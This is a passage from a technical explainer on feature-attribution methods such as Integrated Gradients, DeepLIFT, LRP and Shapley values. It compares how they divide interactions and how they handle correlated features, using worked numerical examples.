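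The proof compares single paths, so it gives no reason to prefer Integrated Gradients to SHAP, which averages over many. Another of their results gives a reason by adding a condition called proportionality. If a model depends only on the sum of its features and the reference is zero, each score must be proportional to the feature's value. For min(x1 + x2, 1) at (1, 3), Integrated Gradients gives 0.25 and 0.75, as the condition requires. Single-reference SHAP gives 0.5 and 0.5, because either feature alone is enough to reach the limit. Proportionality makes sense if x1 and x2 are sums of money from two investors. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that it looks less natural for machine learning, and they think it unlikely that any one method is best. A further result replaces proportionality with a rule about scores per unit of change. If one feature's slope is at least as large as another's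 everywhere, its score per unit must be at least as large too.

All these results take the reference as given, so they do not help in choosing between a black image and a blurred one. Several later methods keep completeness but change the path. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) mentions paths that pass through blurred versions of the image and paths that avoid regions with steep slopes. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) keeps the straight line but averages over references placed along it, so it does not satisfy completeness. Its scores total f(x) minus the average prediction on the line. For min(x, 1) at x = 2, with references spread evenly from 0 to 2, that average is 0.75, and x scores 0.25 instead of 1.

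### Passing a quantity backwards through a network

DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation use the network's internal structure. Each unit in a network receives values a1, a2, … from the previous layer and computes z = b + w1·a1 + w2·a2 + …, where the w's are weights and b is a constant called the bias. It then outputs h(z), where h is a nonlinear activation function such as ReLU.

Relevance propagation starts with the output score and distributes it backward one layer at a time. In ε-LRP, the version that Ancona and colleagues analyse, each unit divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to their terms w_i·a_i in z. A small number ε in the denominator prevents division by zero. According to *What is relevant in a text document?*, the principle behind the method is that the relevance in each layer adds up to the prediction score. Biases complicate this, because a bias is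 also a term in z and can take a share of the relevance, which then never reaches the inputs.

DeepLIFT passes differences back through the network. It runs the network once on the reference and once on the input, and records how much each unit changes. The biases are the same in both runs, so they cancel out. In the weighted sum, each input contributes w_i times its change. For the activation function, the Rescale rule multiplies by the ratio of the change in h(z) to the change in z. Multiplying these factors along each route from a feature to the output and adding up the routes gives the feature's score per unit of change.

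Relevance propagation and DeepLIFT give x different scores in the min(x, 1) example, written as the network 1 − ReLU(1 − x). At x = 2, the ReLU unit outputs 0, so the network's output of 1 comes entirely from the last bias. Relevance propagation therefore assigns all the relevance to that bias and none to x. DeepLIFT with reference 0 uses the changes between x = 0 and x = 2. The unit's z falls from 1 to −1 and its output falls from 1 to 0, a ratio of 0.5, so the score of x is 2·(−1)·0.5·(−1) = 1.

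### When the methods coincide

Ancona and colleagues prove that relevance propagation and DeepLIFT both amount to an ordinary gradient calculation with one substitution. A gradient calculation works backward through the network, multiplying by the weights and by the slope of each activation function. The two methods replace that slope with another ratio. In the table, z̄ is the value of z when the network runs on the reference.

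| Method | Factor at each activation function | Final multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | h′(z), the slope | x_j |
| ε-LRP | h(z)/z | x_j |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | (h(z) − h(z̄))/(z − z̄) | x_j − x′_j |

If every activation function is ReLU, ε-LRP equals gradient × input, because ReLU's slope and its ratio h(z)/z are both 1 for positive z and both 0 for negative z. The proof assumes that ε is small enough to ignore and that biases can receive relevance. Other activation functions break the equality. For tanh at z = 2, the slope is about 0.07 and the ratio about 0.48. The gap is larger for the sigmoid near z = 0, where the function equals 0.5. At z = 0.01 its slope is 0.25 but its ratio is about 50, so a few features can receive nearly all the relevance. In experiments, ε-LRP failed to give meaningful scores for networks with sigmoid units or with softplus units, a smoothed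 form of ReLU.

ε-LRP equals DeepLIFT with a zero reference if the network has no biases and h(0) = 0, which holds for ReLU and tanh. A zero input then produces zero at every unit, so z̄ and h(z̄) vanish from DeepLIFT's ratio. Biases break this equality, as in the min(x, 1) network, and so do activation functions with h(0) ≠ 0.

In a ReLU network without biases, Integrated Gradients with a zero reference gives the same result as the other three methods. Multiplying the input by a positive number t multiplies every unit's value by t, so the same units stay active along the whole line from the reference to the input. The slopes are therefore constant, and their average equals the slope at the input. Most real networks have biases, and their units switch on and off along the line.

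Outside such cases, DeepLIFT only approximates Integrated Gradients. It averages the slope at each unit separately and multiplies the averages, whereas Integrated Gradients averages the slope of the whole network. The average of a product is generally not the product of the averages. Even so, Ancona and colleagues found the two methods highly correlated in most of their tests, especially for simple models. DeepLIFT also needs only one backward pass.

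The approximation broke down for an LSTM, a type of network that multiplies internal signals together. The function ReLU(x1 − 1)·ReLU(x2) illustrates the problem. Its output rises from 0 at the reference (0, 0) to 1 at (2, 1), so completeness requires the feature scores to sum to 1. DeepLIFT, with the ordinary gradient for the multiplication, gives each feature a score of 1, for a total of 2. Integrated Gradients gives 0.75 and 0.25, which sum to 1.

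DeepLIFT can also give different scores to two networks that compute the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues demonstrate this with

ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2)) and ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

The two networks give the same output for every input. At (3, 1) with reference (0, 0), Integrated Gradients attributes 1.5 to the first input and −0.5 to the second in both networks. DeepLIFT gives the same values for the network on the left, but 2 and −1 for the one on the right, because subtracting the 1 inside the inner ReLU changes that unit's ratio. Sundararajan and colleagues consider this a defect, since training could produce either version by chance.

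## The effect of features acting together

In the product example, g = x1·x2, the effect of changing one feature depends on the value of the other. Raising x1 from 0 to 2 at the reference (0, 0) leaves the prediction at 0, but moving x1 from 2 back to 0 at the input (2, 3) lowers the prediction from 6 to 0. Different rules therefore give x1 different contributions:

| Rule | Score of x1 | Score of x2 | Total |
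|---|---|---|---|
| Add one feature to the reference | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Remove one feature from the input | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Shapley value | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3 | 3 | 6 |

Two rules for dividing a joint effect can agree on x1·x2 and disagree on other functions. For example, x1²·x2 equals 12 at (2, 3). The Shapley value assigns 6 to each feature, while Integrated Gradients assigns 8 to x1 and 4 to x2.

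### Functional ANOVA

The functional ANOVA, named after the analysis of variance, splits a function into a constant, a term for each feature and a term for each group of features. With two features,

f(x) = f_∅ + f_1(x1) + f_2(x2) + f_12(x1, x2)

The constant f_∅ is v(∅), the model's output when no feature is known. The terms with one feature are main effects, and the terms with several are interactions. Each term is whatever v(S) contains beyond the terms of smaller groups:

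f_1 = v({1}) − v(∅)

f_12 = v({1, 2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅)

For a group S of any size, where |S| is the number of features in it, the formula is

f_S = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) · v(T), summed over all groups T contained in S, including ∅ and S itself

In the product example, v is 0 for every group except {1, 2}, where it is 6. Both main effects are therefore 0 and the interaction is 6.

Game theorists call the same quantity the Harsanyi dividend, after a 1963 paper by John Harsanyi. It is the part of a group's payoff that no smaller group could have earned. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (Herren, Hahn and Alcantara, 2026) uses the name functional ANOVA only for averages taken over independent features. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) uses it more broadly and defines three versions, one for each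 way of removing features: replacement by a single reference, marginal removal and conditional removal. When features are correlated, conditional removal can produce an interaction term even in a linear model.

An example with three features comes from Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*. A model scores how much a picture looks like a study room:

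score = 3·book + 2·desk·lamp·book

Each feature is 1 if its object is in the picture and 0 if not. Relative to an empty room, a picture with all three objects has a main effect of 3 for the book and a three-way interaction of 2, and all other terms are zero.

### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley proposed his value in 1953 as a way to divide the payoff of a cooperative game among its players. Here the players are features and the payoff is v(S). The Shapley value of feature j is

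φ_j = Σ [|S|!·(d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)], summed over all groups S that do not contain j

The second bracket is what j adds to the group S. The first is the share of all d! orders in which exactly the features in S come before j, so φ_j is the average of what j adds over all orders. Shapley proved that no other rule satisfies these four axioms:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to v of all features minus v(∅). This is completeness, stated for the value function.
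- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every group containing neither of them receive equal scores.
- Null player: a feature that never adds anything scores zero.
- Additivity: the scores for the sum of two value functions are the sums of their scores.

The standard proof also gives the link to the functional ANOVA. Any value function is a constant plus a sum of small games, one per group S, each of which pays f_S if all members of S are present and nothing otherwise. In such a game, features outside S add nothing, so they score zero. The members are interchangeable, so symmetry gives them equal scores, and by efficiency each receives f_S/|S|. Additivity then allows us to add up the small games:

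φ_j = Σ f_S / |S|, summed over all groups S that contain j

Averaging over orders gives the same formula, because the payoff f_S is added when the last member of S joins, and each member is equally likely to be last in a random order. In the study-room example, the book scores 3 + 2/3, or about 3.67, and the desk and the lamp score about 0.67 each.

A direct calculation needs v for all 2^d groups, which is more than a million for 20 features.

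### Main effects in regression

Regression models represent an interaction by adding a product of two features:

f = b0 + b1·x1 + b2·x2 + b12·x1·x2

When a regression includes the product x1·x2, the coefficient b1 is the slope of x1 only where x2 = 0, although analysts often call it the main effect of x1. Suppose a model predicts the fall in blood pressure as 10·dose − 0.1·dose·age. The coefficient 10 is the effect of one unit of the drug on a newborn. Centring age by subtracting 50 rewrites the model as 5·dose − 0.1·dose·(age − 50). The predictions stay the same, but the coefficient of dose is now 5, the effect at age 50. Centring also changes the hypothesis in a significance test of the dose coefficient, from no effect at age 0 to no effect at age 50.

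The main effects in a functional ANOVA depend on the reference in the same way. Around a reference (r1, r2), the product can be written as

x1·x2 = r1·r2 + r2·(x1 − r1) + r1·(x2 − r2) + (x1 − r1)·(x2 − r2)

The four parts are the constant, the two main effects and the interaction. At the input (2, 3), they take these values:

| Reference | Constant | Main effects of x1 and x2 | Interaction | Shapley values |
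|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 and 0 | 6 | 3 and 3 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 and 2 | 2 | 2 and 3 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | 0 and 6 | 0 | 0 and 6 |
| (3, 4) | 12 | −4 and −3 | 1 | −3.5 and −2.5 |

For the full regression model, Fumagalli and colleagues derive a main effect for x1 of (b1 + b12·r2)·(x1 − r1). This is the coefficient of x1 after centring, multiplied by the distance from the reference. The coefficient of the product, b12, is the same for every reference. The Shapley value of x1 is the main effect plus half of the interaction b12·(x1 − r1)·(x2 − r2), so it equals the main effect only if the interaction is zero at that input.

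### Pure, partial and full effects

Fumagalli and colleagues classify methods by how much of the interactions each score includes:

- The pure effect is v({j}) − v(∅). It equals the main effect f_j and leaves out all interactions.
- The partial effect is the main effect plus a share of every interaction that involves the feature. The Shapley value is the standard case.
- The full effect is v of all features minus v of all features except j. It equals the main effect plus the whole of every interaction that involves j, because those are the terms that disappear when j is missing.

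They illustrate this with the function x1 + x2 + x3 + x1·x2 + x1·x2·x3, for independent features with mean 0. At (1, 1, 1), x1 has a pure effect of 1, a partial effect of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 ≈ 1.83 and a full effect of 3. Over all three features, the pure effects total 3, the partial effects 5 and the full effects 8. Only the partial effects add up to the prediction minus the average prediction. Without interactions, each feature's pure, partial and full effects are the same.

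The way of removing features is the other half of the classification:

| Removal | Pure | Partial | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reference | ArchAttribute | Single-reference SHAP, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT | Occlusion |
| Marginal | Partial dependence | SHAP with marginal removal, Expected Gradients, SAGE as usually computed | Permutation importance |
| Conditional | M plot | SHAP with conditional removal, SAGE as defined | Prediction difference, conditional feature importance |

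ArchAttribute adds a feature or group of features to the reference and measures the change in the prediction. A partial dependence plot shows the average prediction with one feature held at each of its values in turn, and an M plot shows the average prediction among cases that actually have that value. Both belong in the table once the overall average prediction is subtracted. Prediction difference works like occlusion but replaces the removed feature with values that are plausible given the other features. Conditional feature importance makes the same kind of replacement but measures the change in the model's error.

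For the global measures, v(S) is the model's performance rather than a single prediction. Permutation importance fits the framework only loosely, because it averages the errors over shuffled values, whereas the framework averages the predictions and then measures the error. The framework does not fully cover LIME, because LIME weights inputs by their distance from the one being explained.

A feature's score can be positive or negative depending on which type of effect is measured. In an example from Fumagalli and colleagues, a language model rated the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable" 0.81 on a scale from −1 to 1, and 0.54 with every word masked. The pure effect of "but" was negative, while its partial and full effects were positive because it interacted positively with both "bad" and "enjoyable". Someone who saw only the pure effects would conclude that "but" made the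 review sound worse.

### Taylor interactions

Integrated Gradients and gradient × input use slopes instead of a value function, but a Taylor expansion brings them into the same scheme. It writes a smooth function as a sum of terms such as

c·(x1 − r1)^a·(x2 − r2)^b

where a and b are whole numbers and c is a constant. A term becomes zero as soon as any of its features returns to the reference value. It therefore behaves like the small games in Shapley's proof, which pay only when all members are present. Deng and colleagues call these terms Taylor interactions if they contain several features, and prove that all the terms with exactly the features in S add up to the Harsanyi dividend f_S for that reference. ReLU networks have no Taylor expansion at their sharp edges, so the analysis uses a smoothed version of them.

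Each method then amounts to a rule for dividing single terms. For x1²·x2, there is only one term, with exponents 2 and 1 and the value 12 at (2, 3):

| Method | What a feature receives from a term | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, single reference | An equal share | 6 and 6 |
| Integrated Gradients | A share in proportion to its exponent | 8 and 4 |
| Occlusion | The whole term | 12 and 12 |
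| Gradient × (input − reference) | The whole term times its exponent | 24 and 12 |

The last row follows from differentiation. The slope of x1² is 2·x1, and multiplying it by x1 gives 2·x1², twice the original term. Integrated Gradients averages the slopes along the line from the reference, which divides the result by the sum of the exponents, here 3. If no feature has an exponent above 1 in any interaction, as in the product example, the proportional shares are equal and Integrated Gradients matches the single-reference Shapley value.

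The two frameworks describe gradient × input differently. Deng and colleagues say that it keeps only a linear term for each feature, because they treat the network as linear at the explained input. Fumagalli and colleagues find that it gives each feature in an interaction the whole effect of that interaction or more. Their description is correct for an expansion around the reference, because the product example has no linear terms around (0, 0), yet gradient × input gives 6 to each feature. The result that places DeepLIFT beside Integrated Gradients applies to each layer separately, so the two methods can still differ for the whole network.

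Integrated Gradients is the only method that follows the exponent rule, dividing each term in proportion to the exponents, and whose scores converge as the Taylor approximation improves. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove this for functions that equal their Taylor series.

### Equal or proportional shares

Equal sharing makes sense when a feature can only be present or absent. The joint effect disappears if any one of the interacting features is missing, so all of them are equally necessary. Deng and colleagues propose three principles for a fair division: a main effect belongs entirely to its own feature, an interaction is divided only among the features involved, and their shares add up to the whole interaction. Occlusion violates the third principle because it gives the whole interaction to every feature involved. Equal and proportional shares both satisfy all three principles, so another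 reason is needed to prefer one.

*Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023) argues for shares proportional to the exponents, using the function x1^100·x2, explained at (2, 2) against (0, 0). The Shapley value gives each feature half of the result, whereas Integrated Gradients gives x1 100/101 of it, which the paper describes as much more equitable. But the exponents depend on how the features are encoded. Suppose a model computes the volume of a box with a square base as side²·height. For a side of 2 and a height of 3, Integrated Gradients gives the side 8 and the height 4. If the data record the area of the base instead of the side, the model becomes area·height, and Integrated Gradients gives each feature 6 for the same box. The Shapley value gives each feature 6 in both cases. As Hama and colleagues explain, it uses only the predictions for inputs in which every feature has either its reference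 value or its explained value, and re-encoding a feature does not change those predictions.

Results from cost sharing also distinguish the two methods. *Unified Shapley Framework to Explain Prediction Drift* (2021) lists proportionality as a property of Integrated Gradients and demand monotonicity as a property of the single-reference Shapley value, which *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) calls baseline Shapley. Demand monotonicity means that if raising a feature can never lower the prediction, raising it must not lower its own score. Integrated Gradients violates this for min(x1, x2) with reference (0, 0). At (2, 3), x1 is the smaller value all along the line from the reference, so it scores 2 and x2 scores 0. Raising x1 to 4 increases the prediction from 2 to 3, but x1's score drops to 0 because x2 is now the smaller value. Under the same change, the Shapley value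 of x1 rises from 1 to 1.5.

### When importance does not add up

In *Beyond Additivity*, Jialai She (2025) objects to the additive scores themselves, writing that researchers often apply the Shapley formula mechanically and rarely check whether its axioms suit their payoffs. One example is a winner-takes-all payoff, where a group is worth as much as its best member. Suppose one feature is worth 3 alone, another is worth 2 alone, and both together are worth 3. The main effects are 3 and 2 and the interaction is −2, so the Shapley values are 2 and 1. On the winner-takes-all view, the features' importances are 3 and 2, and their combined importance is the larger of the two.

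The proposed remedy is to learn an increasing transformation of the payoffs that makes them add up as nearly as possible. For example, two independent sources of error with standard deviations of 3 and 4 have a combined standard deviation of 5 rather than 7, which looks like an interaction of −2. Squaring the standard deviations removes this interaction, because 9 + 16 = 25. Regression analysts take logarithms for the same reason. With the reference (1, 1), the product x1·x2 rises from 1 to 6 at (2, 3), and on a logarithmic scale this increase is log 2 from x1 plus log 3 from x2.

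No strictly increasing transformation can make the payoffs additive in the product example with reference (0, 0). Each feature alone is worth 0 there and the two together are worth 6, and after any such transformation two payoffs of zero still cannot add up to a positive one. A transformation also changes the units, so the new scores no longer divide up the prediction in euros or degrees. The Shapley formula works for any value function, additive or not, because the additivity axiom concerns only how the scores of two games combine. The objection is therefore about how much one number per feature can convey when v(S) is far from a sum of separate feature contributions.

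### Additive models

A generalised additive model is a sum of one-feature curves, f = f_∅ + f_1(x1) + … + f_d(x_d). Linear regression is the case in which every curve is a straight line. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2022) proves that, for these models, SHAP with marginal removal returns each feature's curve exactly, even when the features depend on one another. With conditional removal, the result requires independent features. In the paper's plot of one feature's scores against its values, the points lie almost exactly on the additive model's own curve, although the software only approximates Shapley values. The comparison with regression therefore extends from straight lines to curves as long as features do not interact. When they do interact, cases with the same value of a feature can have different scores for it, so the points scatter.

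A Shapley value does not show whether it comes from a main effect or from interactions. The additive model 1.5·x1 + x2 and the product x1·x2 both predict 6 at (2, 3), and with reference (0, 0) both give Shapley values of 3 and 3. Setting x1 to 0 lowers the prediction to 3 in the additive model and to 0 in the product. Interactions can also cancel each other out. In the model x1·x2 − x1·x3 at (1, 1, 1), one interaction contributes 1/2 to x1 and the other contributes −1/2, so the Shapley value of x1 is zero even though both terms depend on it.

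Bordt and von Luxburg define n-Shapley values, which also score groups of up to n features, to show what the single scores hide. These values recover any model whose interactions involve at most n features, and they give the complete functional ANOVA when n is the total number of features. Interactions among many features are hard to estimate. On a test function with one seven-way interaction, the method reliably detected it but could not measure it precisely with a reasonable number of samples. For interactions among fewer features, too few samples produced main effects that did not exist.

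Enouen and Liu (2025), in *INSTASHAP*, suggest checking whether SHAP scores are adequate by training an additive model on the same data. If the additive model matches the original model's accuracy or reproduces its predictions, they consider SHAP generally trustworthy for that data set. On a bird classification task, the additive model fell far short. Matching accuracy is a weaker criterion than reproducing predictions, which tests the model being explained more directly. Bordt and von Luxburg found that nearest-neighbour classifiers, which predict from the most similar known cases, tended to be less accurate than additive models but contained many high-order interactions. An additive model could pass the accuracy check there while the SHAP scores still mixed main effects with interactions.

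### Standalone effects and effects in context

A less expensive way to expose interactions is to report a feature's effect on its own beside its effect in context. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, compares the explained input with cases drawn from the data. The standalone effect is the average change when a drawn case receives the explained input's value of one feature. The effect in context is the average change when the explained input loses that value and takes the drawn case's value instead. These are the pure and full effects under marginal removal, and their difference is the total of the feature's interactions. From these averages, and from the effect of the remaining features without this one, Oh assigns one of six labels:

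- Inactive: the feature has no relevant effect.
- Standalone: the effect is about the same alone and in context.
- Amplified: the other features strengthen the effect.
- Redundant: the other features already supply the effect.
- Gated: another feature switches the effect off.
- Reversed: the effect has the opposite sign in context.

The logical functions OR and AND show why the strength of an interaction is not enough. Suppose both inputs are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1:

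| | OR at (1, 1) | AND at (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 1 | 0 |
| Average prediction | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Main effect of x1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Interaction | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Shapley value of x1 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Effect of x2 when x1 is unknown | 0.25 | −0.25 |

In the OR function, x1 is redundant because x2 = 1 already makes the output 1, while in the AND function it is gated because x2 = 0 makes the output 0. The two cases differ only in the last row.

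In tests on functions with known logic, interaction values alone never distinguished redundant features from gated ones, while Oh's labels identified them with an accuracy of 0.74 to 0.76. The same labelling rules worked about as well overall when applied to Shapley interaction values, so the improvement comes from the rules, not the new way of estimating effects. Dedicated interaction methods were slightly better at finding which pairs of features interact in fitted models.

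On eight real data sets, 45 to 57% of feature pairs with nearly identical SHAP values received different labels. That share depends partly on the threshold for a relevant effect, since features just above and just below it can receive different labels. The default threshold is a tenth of the standard deviation of the predictions. In a model of medical insurance costs, smoking had a large standalone effect, and its interaction with the other features changed sign at a body-mass index of 30.

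## Leaving a feature out when features are correlated

The Shapley value and the functional ANOVA both depend on v(S). Since a model cannot run with inputs missing, calculating v(S) requires substitutes for the unknown features. The usual substitutes all give the same scores for a linear model with independent features. If the features are correlated, they can give different scores even for a linear model.

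### Four removal rules

In the formulas below, x_S stands for the explained values of the features in S, and "rest" for all other features.

- Fixed replacement takes the missing values from one reference input r: v(S) = f(x_S, r_rest).
- Marginal removal averages over draws of the missing features from their overall distribution: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)].
- Conditional removal averages over cases that share the known values: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].
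- Refitting uses a new model f_S, trained on the features in S alone: v(S) = f_S(x_S).

Marginal removal draws the missing features together, so it keeps the correlations among them and breaks only their link to the known features. Some methods draw each missing feature separately, which breaks the correlations among them too. If the model is the product x1·x2 and the features are distributed as in the linear example, the average output with neither feature known is 0.5 when the two are drawn together and 0 when they are drawn separately.

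Conditional and marginal removal agree when the features are independent, because knowing some of them then gives no information about the rest. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that marginal removal also agrees with fixed replacement by the mean if f is linear, even when features are correlated.

Refitting agrees with conditional removal if f is the true regression function, the average of Y given all features, and each new model is the average of Y given the features it uses. The average outcome among cases with x1 = 1 then equals the average of f among those cases. Otherwise the two methods can differ. Suppose Y still depends on both features as in the linear example, but the fitted model is 3·x1. When only x2 = −1 is known, the expected x1 is −0.5, so conditional removal gives 3·(−0.5) = −1.5. The best new model trained on x2 alone predicts −2.5, because it is fitted to the data and doesn't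 depend on the original model.

### Removal, behaviour and summary

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows that 26 published methods differ in only three choices: how they remove features, which model behaviour they examine, and how they summarise the effects. The behaviour may be a single prediction or the error over a whole data set. The summary may be the effect of removing one feature from the full set, a Shapley value, the coefficients of a fitted additive model, or a list of the most influential features. Any removal rule can be combined with any behaviour and any summary, and the paper tests more than 60 new combinations.

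| Method | Removal | Behaviour | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Fixed replacement | One prediction | Remove one feature |
| Prediction difference | Conditional | One prediction | Remove one feature |
| LIME for images | Fixed replacement | One prediction | Fitted additive model |
| KernelSHAP, SHAP's general-purpose algorithm | Marginal | One prediction | Shapley value |
| Permutation importance | Marginal | Error over the data | Remove one feature |
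| LOCO | Refitting | Error over the data | Remove one feature |
| SAGE, as defined | Conditional | Error over the data | Shapley value |

Permutation importance and LOCO, for example, differ only in the removal rule.

Some techniques do not fully remove a feature. In the framework of Covert and colleagues, v(S) must depend only on the features in S. Blurring part of an image violates this requirement because large objects, such as mountains, remain visible. LIME for tables also violates it because it draws the replacement from a distribution that depends on the value it is meant to hide.

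### The linear example

In the linear example, f = 3·x1 + x2 and the explained input is (1, −1). Under marginal removal, an unknown feature averages 0. Under conditional removal, its average depends on the known feature through the correlation of 0.5, so an unknown x2 averages 0.5 when x1 = 1, and an unknown x1 averages −0.5 when x2 = −1. Conditional removal therefore gives v({1}) = 3 + 0.5 = 3.5 and v({2}) = −1.5 − 1 = −2.5.

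| Model and rule | v(∅) | v({1}) | v({2}) | v({1, 2}) | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3·x1 + x2, marginal | 0 | 3 | −1 | 2 | 3 and −1 |
| 3·x1 + x2, conditional | 0 | 3.5 | −2.5 | 2 | 4 and −2 |
| 3·x1, marginal | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 and 0 |
| 3·x1, conditional | 0 | 3 | −1.5 | 3 | 3.75 and −0.75 |

Under conditional removal, the functional ANOVA of 3·x1 + x2 has main effects of 3.5 and −2.5 and an interaction of 2 − 3.5 + 2.5 = 1, although the model is a plain sum. The main effect of x1 includes 0.5 for the expected contribution of x2 given x1, and the main effect of x2 includes −1.5 for the expected contribution of x1 given x2. These two estimates total −1, and the interaction of 1 removes them once both values are known.

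For any two features with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ, and a model β1·x1 + β2·x2, the same steps give

conditional score of x1 = β1·x1 + (ρ/2)·(β2·x1 − β1·x2)

The first term is the marginal score. The second is a transfer, added to x1's score and subtracted from x2's. At (1, −1) the transfer is 0.25·(1 + 3) = 1.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen and colleagues observe that conditional removal splits credit between correlated features, using an example with positive coefficients and an input of (1, 1, 1). The linear example behaves the same way at (1, 1), where the scores move from 3 and 1 to 2.5 and 1.5, but at (1, −1) the scores move further apart. With a correlation of 1, both features always have the same value, and each receives half of the total whatever the coefficients are.

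### The case for marginal removal

Defenders of marginal removal object to scores like the −0.75 above. They think x2 should score zero because the model 3·x1 does not use it. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives an extreme case in which two features are either both 0 or both 1, with equal probability, and the model returns x1. At (1, 1), conditional removal gives 0.25 to each feature, while marginal removal gives 0.5 to x1 and 0 to x2.

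In *The many Shapley values for model explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi found the same effect in a linear model of diabetes progression. Seven of its ten features had coefficients of zero, yet conditional removal gave them non-zero scores. They warn that someone checking a model for fairness could wrongly conclude that it is sensitive to a forbidden feature.

These scores don't break Shapley's null player axiom, because the axiom applies to v, not f. In the 3·x1 model, learning x2 changes v from 0 to −1.5, so x2 is not a null player. The disagreement is over whether the axiom should also hold for the model, and neither answer follows from Shapley's theorem.

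Marginal removal can also conflict with the axioms when they are applied to the model itself. For example, if f = x1 + x2 and the features are independent with means 1.2 and 1.7, their scores at (2, 2) are 0.8 and 0.3, even though their values are equal and swapping them never changes the model's output. Sundararajan and Najmi count this as a failure of symmetry, but Janzing and colleagues find it sensible because the value further from its mean moves the prediction further from the average.

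Janzing and colleagues also give a causal argument, which distinguishes a person's real features from the numbers entered into the program. The entered numbers cause the program's output, regardless of what causes what in the world. Setting some of these numbers by hand doesn't change the distribution of the others, so the average output after this intervention is the marginal average, E[f(x_S, X_rest)]. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with conditional averages and used marginal ones as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues conclude that the marginal averages are the right quantity, and that better estimates of the conditional averages would make SHAP worse.

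The argument holds for questions about the program, but it does not show that changing one input while holding the others fixed is the intervention a user cares about. When a patient loses weight, their body mass index also falls, so an input that combines the new weight with the old index describes no real patient.

### The case for conditional removal

Marginal removal combines values from different cases, and some combinations are impossible. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, note that shuffling pregnancy status in data that include sex produces pregnant men. *Variable importance without impossible data* gives two more examples: patients whose systolic blood pressure is below their diastolic pressure, and people who graduated from high school before they were born. The problem is worse for features computed from other features. If x3 is always x1·x2, almost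 every independent draw of x3 is inconsistent with the known x1 and x2. Chen and colleagues report that Frye and colleagues raised the same objection to marginal Shapley values.

The model still returns a number for such inputs, but the training data did little to determine it. Hooker and Mentch show the effect in simulated data with known coefficients. Five of ten features had a coefficient of 1, and two of those five had a correlation of 0.9 with each other. In random forests and neural networks trained on 2,000 cases, shuffling made these two look more important than the other three, and often more important than a feature with a coefficient of 1.2. Linear models gave the correct ranking because they extend the same slopes to regions without data.

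A smaller simulation shows how the error arises. The outcome was x1 plus a little noise. The other feature, x2, had no effect on the outcome but had a correlation of 0.9 with x1, so almost no training cases combined a high x1 with a low x2. For those combinations, each tree in the forest predicted the average outcome from a neighbouring region that did contain cases, and in some trees that region had a low x1 as well. The forest's predictions for those combinations therefore varied with x2. The score for x2 accurately describes the forest but is misleading about the process that generated the data.

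Someone can also exploit this freedom deliberately. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes work by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminate on realistic inputs but behave differently on the artificial ones KernelSHAP generates, so the scores made the models look fair. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes three alternatives to unrestricted shuffling that reduce or eliminate extrapolation.

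Marginal and conditional removal reflect different views about which models should get the same explanation. Suppose x1 and x2 are always equal. The models 3·x1 + x2, 4·x1 and 4·x2 then make the same prediction in every case that can occur. At (1, 1), with means of 0, marginal removal gives x1 and x2 scores of 3 and 1 for the first model, 4 and 0 for the second, and 0 and 4 for the third. Conditional removal gives 2 and 2 for all three. The marginal scores help someone debugging the program, who needs to know which columns it reads, but the differences between them don't matter to someone who wants to learn about the data, because no data could distinguish the three models.

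Covert and colleagues also argue from probability that if v(S) is to predict Y from the features in S, it must agree with the predictions from all features. In the linear example, the average prediction for cases with x1 = 1 is 3.5, so a prediction of 3 from x1 alone contradicts the model's output. They prove that, for a given distribution of the features, only conditional removal avoids such contradictions. The proof depends on reading v(S) as a prediction. Janzing and colleagues reject that reading and treat v(S) as the average output after someone has set certain inputs.

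### Choosing by purpose

Chen and colleagues argue that neither rule is right in general. They call marginal removal "true to the model" and conditional removal "true to the data", and support each with an experiment.

The first example concerns a bank's explanation to rejected applicants. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict default on loans from the LendingClub website. They ranked each applicant's features by marginal score and by conditional score, then set up to ten features to their means in each order. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This was almost certain in advance, because logistic regression is linear in the log odds, the scale they used, so setting a feature to its mean changes the prediction by exactly its marginal score. The test also assumes that an applicant can change one feature without changing those correlated with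 it.

In the second experiment, Chen and colleagues looked for genes that affect the response to a cancer drug. They used real gene-expression data from leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a lasso, a linear regression that penalises the absolute size of the coefficients and tends to pick one feature from a correlated group and drop the others. Ranking genes by their conditional scores recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal scores, because genes that the lasso had dropped could still receive credit. An elastic net, which also penalises squared coefficients, spreads weight across correlated genes. Its marginal scores reflected the correlations better than the lasso's did, so choosing a different model can provide part of the advantage of conditional removal.

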